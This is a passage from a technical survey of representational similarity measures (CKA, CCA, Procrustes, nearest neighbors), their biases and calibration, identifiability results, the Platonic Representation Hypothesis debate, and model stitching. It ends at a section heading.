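A similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps stops working when there are fewer inputs than coordinates. Suppose the activation table $X$ has 1,000 rows (inputs), 4,096 columns (coordinates) and rank 1,000. For any other table of the same shape and rank, some invertible linear map turns $X$ into it, so the score must give all of those tables the same value. CCA, for instance, finds a perfect match between any two of them.

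Their second reason is that applying an invertible map to a network's inputs can change how it trains. Plain gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what the network learns first, but rotating them doesn't. The argument is weaker for most language models because they are trained with Adam, whose steps depend on the choice of axes.

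The third reason is the empirical finding that independently trained networks tend to agree on their largest principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. A score that ignores stretching doesn't distinguish two networks that agree on these components from two that agree only on their smallest ones.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested how well each score matches layers across networks. They trained ten image classifiers, each with ten layers, from different starting weights. For every layer of one network, they looked up the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3 percent of the time with CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, and 15.1 percent with the best variant of CCA. People often give this result as their reason for using CKA, but it comes from convolutional networks. When the researchers repeated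 the test on transformers, all the scores did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best.

### Wide models look alike when there are few inputs

CKA gives unrelated activations a score well above 0 unless the number of inputs $n$ is much larger than the width $d$. For example, two $n \times d$ tables of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 should ideally score 0, because the tables are unrelated.

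1. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. Its average is 0, but its average square is $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the numerator of CKA averages $nd^2$.
2. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ squares, and its average square is $n^2 + 2n$. The other $d(d-1)$ entries again have an average square of $n$. Together they give $nd(n+d+1)$, and the same holds for $Y^\top Y$.
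3. The score is therefore about

$$\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)} = \frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

With a width of 4,096 and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations score 0.80. Getting the baseline below 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula that also covers tables of different widths. It is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the two models' values of $d/(n+d+1)$. With 1,000 inputs, a table of width 4,096 scores about 0.64 against unrelated data of width 1,024 and 0.85 against unrelated data of width 8,192. Someone comparing one model with several others could mistake this gap for a real difference in similarity.

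Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so in both models each input's activation vector has a large dot product with itself and small ones with all the others. The matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ therefore have nearly the same large diagonal, which raises the CKA score.

The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a vector of ones. The debiased estimator replaces the numerator of CKA with

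$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

and treats the two norms in the denominator in the same way. The first term compares the remaining dot products, and the other two do the work of centering. Unrelated data now score about 0 on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried this on random tables with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. Ordinary CKA gave 0.976, exactly as the formula predicts, and debiased CKA gave 0.001.

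The bias is usually smaller in real models than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. If the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_i$, the same calculation gives the same formula with $d$ replaced by the effective dimension $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. For 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 plus one outlier of variance 4,096, the effective dimension is only about 4.

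Tang and colleagues tested REEF, a method that uses CKA on 200 inputs to detect whether one language model derives from another. Debiasing CKA lowered the average score between unrelated models only from 0.718 to 0.646, and it didn't make REEF reliable. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated, than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.685 versus 0.674).

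Debiased scores still need a baseline. Across seven pretrained models, none derived from another, Tang and colleagues found debiased scores between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average was still 0.46. Untrained transformers evidently preserve enough of a text's structure to look fairly similar. A score of 0.46 between trained models, though far above zero, would therefore not be evidence that they had learned the same thing.

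### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this favors deep models. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 80-layer models allow 6,400. Even if all the scores are noise, the highest of 6,400 will usually be higher than the highest of 144. The inflation grows slowly, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons, but it adds to the bias from width, and deep models tend to be wide.

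Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once by measuring what the whole procedure would report if the models had nothing in common:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model, in the same order for all its layers, so that inputs no longer line up with their counterparts.
3. Compute all the scores again and take the new maximum. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
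4. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of these results exceed, and report

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the highest score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.10, it would be 0.83. The shuffle moves whole rows, so rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change the result. Parallel analysis shuffled column by column, which made it depend on the axes.

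The maximum over layer pairs should be taken after shuffling, so that the maximum itself is calibrated. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the score on random data still rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum removed this trend. The method works for any score, and for linear CKA alone it closely matches the existing bias corrections.

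Mutual nearest neighbors needs much less correction. If two models are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbors in one list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of appearing in the other. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1 percent, regardless of the models' width. Procrustes distance, like CKA, has a bias that depends on width. This difference affects conclusions about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve. Calibration removed most of the trend in CKA, but the trend in neighbor overlap largely remained.

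Calibration assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same document are not, because they share a topic and a style. Shuffling tokens individually destroys these similarities along with the pairing, which can set the threshold too low. Shuffling whole documents, or using one token from each, would be safer.

A calibrated score above zero shows only that two models have something in common. Two language models given the same text will almost always score above zero. To find out whether training made them similar, we also need to score untrained copies.

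### A few strong directions can decide the score

CKA becomes easier to interpret if we write it in terms of principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th component and $u_i$ the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. With $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for $Y$, Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

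CCA weights the same squared overlaps equally, while in CKA a component with ten times the variance in both models counts a hundred times as much.

Suppose one model has one component with variance 10 and ten with variance 1, and a second model shares the large component but has unrelated noise in the other ten. Half of the total variance then has no counterpart in the other model. With many inputs, the Procrustes cosine is about 0.5, but CKA is $100/110$, or 0.91. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule that replacing component $k$, which has variance $\lambda_k$, with noise lowers CKA by $\lambda_k^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ and the Procrustes cosine by $\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i$.

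This is a serious problem for language models, whose residual streams often contain a few outlier dimensions with enormous values. If two models each have an outlier dimension that is large on the same tokens, CKA between them can be close to 1 whatever else they represent. A large sample and a debiased estimator do not prevent this, because the outliers also lower the effective dimension, which reduces the bias from width.

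Cloos and colleagues tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They gradually adjusted random numbers to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked how well a simple classifier could tell from the numbers whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the color or the motion of some dots. In one dataset, the numbers reached a CKA close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. In another, the score at which the classifier recovered most of the information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure, so there is no general cutoff for a "good" score.

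In a direct comparison on one dataset, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA put little constraint on the Procrustes score. Procrustes distance also has a clearer connection to the information in a representation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalization, this distance limits how much the outputs of linear decoders trained on the two representations can differ on average. It therefore makes sense to report Procrustes distance alongside CKA. We can also remove the strongest components from both tables and recompute CKA to see whether the rest of the representation agrees.

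### When the inputs determine the result

A similarity score measures how closely two models' activations match on a particular set of inputs, and the structure of that set can raise or lower the score.

Suppose half of the texts are in English and half in Chinese. Almost any language model separates the two languages, so almost any two models will have a high similarity score, even if their activations have nothing else in common. Gröger and colleagues mention earlier work that uses regression to remove the similarity of the inputs. Here, we could also shuffle the texts only within each language. The shuffled scores would then include the similarity due to language, and the calibrated score would measure what the models share beyond it.

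Scores can also be too low. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers networks whose inputs are points on a circle. Suppose one network has four ReLU neurons that respond to the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a second network has the same four directions turned by 45 degrees. The next layer can recover the input exactly from either network's activations, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. If the test inputs are the first network's four directions, each input activates one neuron in the first network, so the activations for two different inputs always have a dot product of 0. In the second network, each input activates two neurons and neighboring inputs share one of them, so the activations for neighboring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. The CKA between the networks is 0.82,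 although both can compute exactly the same function.

The problem arises because no point on a circle is special, so nothing in the task determines where the neurons' directions should start. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 small networks they trained to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' starting angles were, the lower their CKA was (correlation −0.91). A network's starting angle had no clear relation to how well it reconstructed the images.

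The effect shrinks quickly with more neurons of the same kind, but training sometimes left only a few of them active or made many respond to the same direction. Correcting for the effect requires knowing the symmetries of the inputs, which nobody has listed for ordinary text. The experiments don't measure how large the effect is in language models, but they do show that a low score can't prove that two models compute different things.

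*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether models that look similar on one set of images also look similar on another. Whether they did depended mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture or size. A similarity score from one dataset may therefore not hold for another, so it's worth repeating the comparison on several kinds of text.

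### Changing the score without changing the function

People can also change a score deliberately. Murphy and colleagues report that work by Davari and colleagues from 2022 and 2023 showed CKA to be sensitive to shifting the activations of some inputs. Targeted changes could raise or lower the score almost at will without changing the network's behavior.

Suppose a model has a one-dimensional activation that equals 1 on 500 inputs and −1 on another 500, and its next layer uses only the sign. In a copy of the model, the activation is 1,001 instead of 1 on one of the positive inputs. The copy gives the same answer on every input, but the CKA between the two models' activations drops from 1 to 0.004. This happens because CKA in one dimension is the squared correlation, and a single point now accounts for almost all the variance in the copy.

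We can guard against this by checking whether a few inputs account for most of the score. Mutual nearest neighbors is also much less sensitive, since one distant point can change only its own neighbor list and the few other lists that included it. Saha and colleagues go further and score each input separately. They use one set of inputs to rotate many models' activations into a common frame, then measure how closely the activations match on each new input. Using new inputs matters because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit noise.

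Irrelevant activity can also hide a similarity between networks. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) considered training networks to solve a task in a new way by penalizing their similarity to an existing network. They noticed that a network could avoid the penalty by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with irrelevant activity, which can bring both CKA and RSA arbitrarily close to zero.

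For example, let model A have one coordinate $a$ with variance 1, and let model B have the same coordinate plus an unrelated one with variance 100. Their CKA is 0.01. Predicting B's activations from A's explains only 1 percent of the variance, but predicting A's from B's explains 100 percent. Qian and Pehlevan therefore used regression in the second direction as their penalty. Regression in that direction is also useful for asking whether one model contains what another represents, a common question that a symmetric score like CKA can't answer.

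### Tests against known differences

These scores can fail in so many ways that it is hard to choose one by argument alone, so some researchers have tested them on models whose differences are known. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) requires a score to respond to changes that affect what a model can do, such as deleting important directions from its activations, but not to changes that don't, such as a different random seed. CKA and CCA often did poorly on the paper's tests, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. The paper suggests that CKA's emphasis on the largest components makes it miss moderate differences that affect performance on unfamiliar data.

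Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran a much larger comparison of 24 scores on 14 architectures for text, images and graphs. They used six tests:

- Are models with similar accuracy more similar?
- Are models with similar individual predictions more similar?
- Can the score tell models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones?
- Can it tell apart models that relied to different degrees on an artificial hint in the training data?
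- Can it tell apart models trained on differently altered copies of the data?
- Are neighboring layers of a model more similar than distant ones?

No similarity score did best in every case. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. A simple measure of neighbor overlap did best for image models, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the upper half without standing out.

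CKA's first place in language is also an average over very uneven results. On a BERT model that classifies movie reviews, its score tracked the distance between layers with a correlation of 0.96. But it scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating the models that used the artificial hint from the others, and the best measure scored just 0.64. On an image classifier, CKA scored 1.00 on the same test. This test is probably the most relevant of the six for interpretability, since it concerns whether two models use the same features.

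Small decisions in the calculation can matter as much as the choice of score. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both tables to the same size. On BERT, scaling improved the correlation with layer distance from 0.89 to 0.99, but it reduced the ability to recognize models trained on random labels from 0.86 to 0.49, presumably because the size of the activations helped distinguish them.

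Except in its test of layer order, ReSi uses only the last hidden layer of classification models, and its largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters. The same ranking may not hold for the middle layers of two large chat models. It would be safer to run a small test of the same kind first, for example by fine-tuning copies of one model with and without a known hint and checking whether the chosen score separates the two groups at those layers.

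## Whether training on the same task produces the same representation

Comparing models is most useful if training tends to produce the same representation, because a finding about one model would then hold for others after a change of coordinates. If two language models make exactly the same predictions, their last-layer representations are provably the same up to a change of coordinates. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers, or models whose predictions differ even slightly.

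### Equal predictions fix the last layer up to a linear map

Let $f(x)$ be the activation that a language model multiplies by its unembedding after reading the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the unembedding's row for token $y$. The probability that $y$ comes next is

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models of this form have the same width $d$ and agree on all these probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one model's $f$ into the other's. In the proof, primes mark the second model.

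1. Pick two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Both models give the same ratio $p(a\mid x)/p(b\mid x)$.
2. The denominators cancel in this ratio, so taking logarithms gives $(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x) = (g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x)$.
3. Do this for $d$ pairs of tokens, and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then $L f(x) = L' f'(x)$.
4. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x) = L^{-1}L' f'(x)$.

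The matrices don't depend on $x$, so one map works for every text, and we could compute it from the two unembeddings without running either model. The fourth step requires at least $d+1$ tokens with sufficiently varied unembedding vectors. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so it easily has enough.

The result is stronger for RMSNorm transformers with absorbed gains, because every $f(x)$ has the same length and a linear map that preserves the lengths of enough different vectors must be orthogonal. Two such models with equal predictions would therefore match at the last layer up to a rotation.

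The proof uses only the final dot product, so it doesn't matter how a model arrives at $f(x)$. Two models could compute the same last layer with different circuits. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This result fits the theorem but isn't a strict test of it, since the four models differ in width and in their predictions.

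### Why nearly equal predictions are not enough

Separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even when the KL divergence between two models' distributions is arbitrarily small, there may be no linear map that comes close to matching their representations.

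Their idea works with four labels in two dimensions. Suppose a classifier places its images of cats, dogs, trucks and ships at

$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (-1,0),\quad (0,-1),$$

and the unembedding vector of each label points the same way with length 10. A second classifier swaps the places of dogs and trucks. Both give the correct label a probability of about 99.99 percent, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. But cats and trucks are opposites in the first model and perpendicular in the second, and a linear map always sends opposites to opposites. Making the unembedding vectors longer brings the predictions even closer together without changing the activations.

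In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two representations never exceeded 0.001.

The theorem fails here because its proof uses the logarithms of all probabilities, including tiny ones. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the difference barely affects the KL divergence, but the natural logarithms differ by 13.8. Language models give most tokens tiny probabilities after most texts, so many such differences are possible.

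Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but an average canonical correlation of 0.55. Their predictions were not close, though, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the case shows only that models with similar loss can have different representations, which is a weaker point than the theorem. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into an order around a circle, and a wider layer would put less pressure on training to settle on a particular order.

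A stricter measure of the distance between two models, which compares how their log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, does guarantee similar representations when the distance is small enough. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other, their $d$-dimensional representations differ by at most $2d\epsilon$, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. In GPT-2 small, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, which is far too large. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer on this measure and also had more similar representations.

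### Hidden layers in linear networks

No comparable theorem exists for the hidden layers, where interpretability researchers do most of their work. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain part of the difficulty by working out every solution of a two-layer linear network, which computes $W_2W_1x$. They describe its hidden layer by the dot products between the activations of different inputs, which CKA also uses.

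Suppose the task is to copy a two-dimensional input. Two of the solutions are

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden activations of equal length in the first network. In the second, one activation is a hundred times as long as the other, although both networks compute the same function. Conversely, if we keep $W_1$ and replace $W_2$, the representation stays the same and the function changes.

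With more hidden neurons, this freedom is almost unlimited. Braun and colleagues found a solution to a classification task whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant when plotted. They also took a ReLU network that recognizes handwritten digits and reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set.

They then found that good performance on new data doesn't favor one representation over the others, because the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with nearly arbitrary hidden layers. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't either, because the error the noise adds depends only on the product $W_2W_1$.

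Noise in the weights does favor particular solutions. In the copying example, adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the average squared error by about $4\sigma^2$ in the first network and $200\sigma^2$ in the second. In general, the solutions most robust to this noise minimize $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, where $X$ contains the inputs. They all have the same dot products between hidden activations, so their hidden layers agree up to a rotation.

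Minimizing the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay encourages, also leads to a single set of dot products, but usually not the set that weight noise favors. Two networks with the same function can therefore have different dot products if training selected them by different criteria.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reach a similar conclusion for linear autoencoders. Without weight decay, and with infinitely small training steps, the starting weights influence the final geometry. Weight decay removes the resulting differences between runs, but training on more data doesn't. However, several of their predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so we shouldn't expect weight decay to remove these differences as completely in a language model.

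Braun and colleagues' results also complicate a common test, which uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. How accurate the predictions were depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. A hidden layer that keeps a lot of irrelevant information about the input can predict many other layers, including those of networks that compute a different function.

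### Hidden layers in nonlinear networks

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extend this work to networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear neurons. They prove that a broad class of function-preserving symmetries affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or by undoing these changes.

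An added neuron can dominate a similarity score even if it has no effect on the output, and a wider network has room for more such neurons. Theiss and colleagues measured similarity by correlating the dot products in a network with those in a reference, such as another network or a brain recording. The range of correlations a network can reach without changing its function grows with its width, up to limits that don't depend on the function. If the number of test inputs exceeds the number of input dimensions by at most one, the correlation can typically get arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference. With 100 test inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

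As in the linear case, choosing the weights with the smallest norm can restore a unique geometry under some technical conditions. This choice removes neurons that have no effect and makes each remaining feature's influence proportional to its contribution to the output. Theiss and colleagues argue that if models grow along with their tasks, the number of possible representations need not shrink. They see this as a limit on contravariance theory, which predicts that harder tasks leave fewer solutions.

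These proofs show that such networks exist, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. An unused neuron with large incoming weights, for example, increases the penalty from weight decay without reducing the loss. The symmetries also don't affect every comparison. Applying them to an MLP inside a transformer would change the neurons' activations but not the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so similarity scores for the stream would stay the same.

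### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Theory thus allows trained models to differ a great deal, but they may still become alike in practice. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging toward "a shared statistical model of reality," even if they differ in training objective, data or modality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover more and more of the world that casts them.

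The main evidence comes from mutual nearest neighbors, a measure of the share of an input's closest neighbors that two models have in common. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photos of places and found that models that did well on a range of other tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models. Longer and more detailed captions increased the agreement.

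The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the agreement is clearly real. But most neighbors still differ, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is noise or a real difference between the models.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized case. Some models learn by telling things that occur together from things that don't, and with enough data, the dot product of two activations approaches the pointwise mutual information

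$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

up to a constant. If apples and the color red each appear in 1 percent of scenes, and together in 0.1 percent, this is $\log 10$, or 2.3. Now suppose that every scene has exactly one image and one description, and that neither loses any information. The probabilities are then the same for both, and so are the dot products, apart from the constant. After centering, the two representations would match up to a rotation.

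Real images and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not capture what it is like to watch a solar eclipse, and that it's hard to draw the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech." They expect models to converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information, and they don't expect systems built for a single narrow task to converge.

Some critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The idealized argument partly answers this because its endpoint is a specific set of dot products. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the similarity may partly reflect spurious correlations. Two models trained on similar web pages could agree because they learned the same mistakes, so even real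 agreement would not show that models have recovered reality.

### Agreement on neighbors but not on distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models, and used null calibration to correct for the size of the models. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after the correction:

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
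|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The models' representations became more similar in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same result when the video model was large enough.

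Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that models converge only on which inputs they represent near each other, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models that agree on all distances also agree on all neighbors.

Two models can have the same neighbors but different distances because their training objectives differ. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealized pair of models that learn from the same data. If the squared distance between two inputs is $D$ in the first model, it approaches $2(1-e^{-D/(2t)})$ in the second, where $t$ is a constant of the training objective. With $t = 0.1$, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.99 and 2.00. The order is the same, but in the second model nearly every input beyond the closest neighbors is equally far away. CKA between these models stays below 1 however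 much data they learn from.

### Replies to the Aristotelian hypothesis

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, You and colleagues connected all of each model's inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest possible network of links, and counted the links that two models share. This score is global but ignores exact distances, and it still rose with model size after calibration. When they also required the link lengths to match, the trend flattened. They conclude that models converge on global structure too, though much less on distances.

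However, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor result, and no trend with size has been established for the remaining links.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the trend in CKA really disappears. Calibration subtracts the highest score that chance produces in any pair of layers, and that pair may not be the one that matches best. Suppose the best match rises from 0.5 in a small model to 0.6 in a large one, while the highest chance score rises from 0.4 to 0.55 because another layer's effective dimension has grown much larger. The calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11, even though the best match improved. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration changed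 the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues looked only at the middle layer or only at the last one, the trend kept its direction after calibration. So it remains open whether models converge globally.

Another reply is that the measured agreement depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested vision and language models on much larger sets and found that neighbor overlap collapsed unless the number of neighbors grew as well. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a change of scale. The ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1 percent of 1,024 images but the closest 0.001 percent of a million, so two models have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger set. The score stayed nearly stable when the neighbors remained a fixed percentage of the inputs. The models therefore agree to some extent on which images are broadly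 similar, but much less on which is the most similar.

Gröger and colleagues took their language models from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families of 2022 and 2023. The trend may have continued, leveled off or reversed in more capable models since.

### What we could transfer between models

These kinds of agreement differ in what they would let us transfer between models. If a linear map $A$ turns the second model's activations into the first's, we can transfer both steering vectors and probes, but by different rules. A steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, which preserves its dot product with each activation. With $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) as a steering vector and (0.5, 1) as a probe. If $A$ is a rotation, as in the idealized Platonic argument, the two rules are the same, and the angles between features also stay the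 same.

Agreement on neighbors doesn't allow either transfer. Suppose that three inputs have these activations in two models:

$$\text{Model A: } (-1,0),\; (0,1),\; (1,0) \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } (-1,0),\; (0,0),\; (1,0).$$

In both models, the second input is equally close to the other two, and those two are the furthest apart. A linear probe along the second axis detects the second input in model A, but no linear probe can do this in model B because the second input lies halfway between the others. We could still transfer a method between the models if it relies only on which inputs are closest, such as labeling a new text based on the most similar known texts.

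Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that a linear map relates two models' hidden layers or that the layers share neighbors, so we have to test for both. The results so far suggest that linear maps between current models work partially. Probes transferred between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models kept most of their accuracy, but the best linear map between two Qwen models left about half of the variance unexplained. So a map can be good enough for a particular probe without capturing everything the other model represents.

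## Model stitching and causal exchange between models

A linear map from model A to model B can leave half of B's variance unexplained and still carry everything that B needs for its task. Model stitching tests for this directly. It runs an input through the early layers of A, translates the activation with a small trained map, and feeds the result into the later layers of B. If $f_{\le i}$ stands for A's layers up to layer $i$, $g_{>j}$ for B's layers after layer $j$, and $T$ for the map, the stitched model is

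$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Both models stay frozen, and training adjusts only $T$. The map is usually affine (a matrix plus a constant vector), and a transformer uses the same one at every token position. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) scores the stitched model by dividing its accuracy by B's. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) instead subtracts B's loss from the stitched model's.

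Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of stitching in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a general way to compare representations. It argues that stitching suits this purpose better than similarity scores and can lead to different conclusions. A score such as CKA doesn't test whether B's later layers could use A's information. A shared outlier dimension can raise the score, and a stretched axis can lower it, whether or not B could use that information.

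### Why the map and its training matter

Bansal and colleagues intended the map $T$ only to align the two representations, so it has to be simple. If $T$ could be any function, and A's activations contained enough information to reconstruct the input, $T$ could reconstruct it and apply B's own early layers. Stitching would then succeed for every such A. Without a map, stitching would fail even between two copies of one model whose neurons are in a different order. Affine maps are a compromise between these extremes.

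Near the output, even an affine stitching map can be too flexible. Suppose the only part of B after the stitch is a matrix $W$ with one row per class. The stitched model multiplies A's activation by $WT$, and if the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, a suitable $T$ can make this product any matrix of the same shape. Training $T$ then amounts to training a new linear classifier on A's activations, and B contributes nothing. Insulla and colleagues likewise find that the stitching error reduces to an ordinary prediction error when the rest of B is linear. For late layers, it therefore makes sense to check whether the stitched model does better than a linear probe trained on A.

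The training objective matters just as much. In task loss matching, the most common choice, $T$ learns to make the stitched model give correct answers. In direct matching, $T$ learns to reproduce B's own activations by minimizing the average of

$$\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert,$$

which requires no labels. Suppose B's activation is (1, 1) for every cat and (−1, 1) for every dog, and B's next layer uses the first coordinate as its score for "cat." Direct matching aims for exactly these two vectors. Task loss matching can send cats to (50, −7), since the loss keeps falling as the first coordinate grows, even though B never produces such an activation itself.

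### Stitching random noise into a classifier

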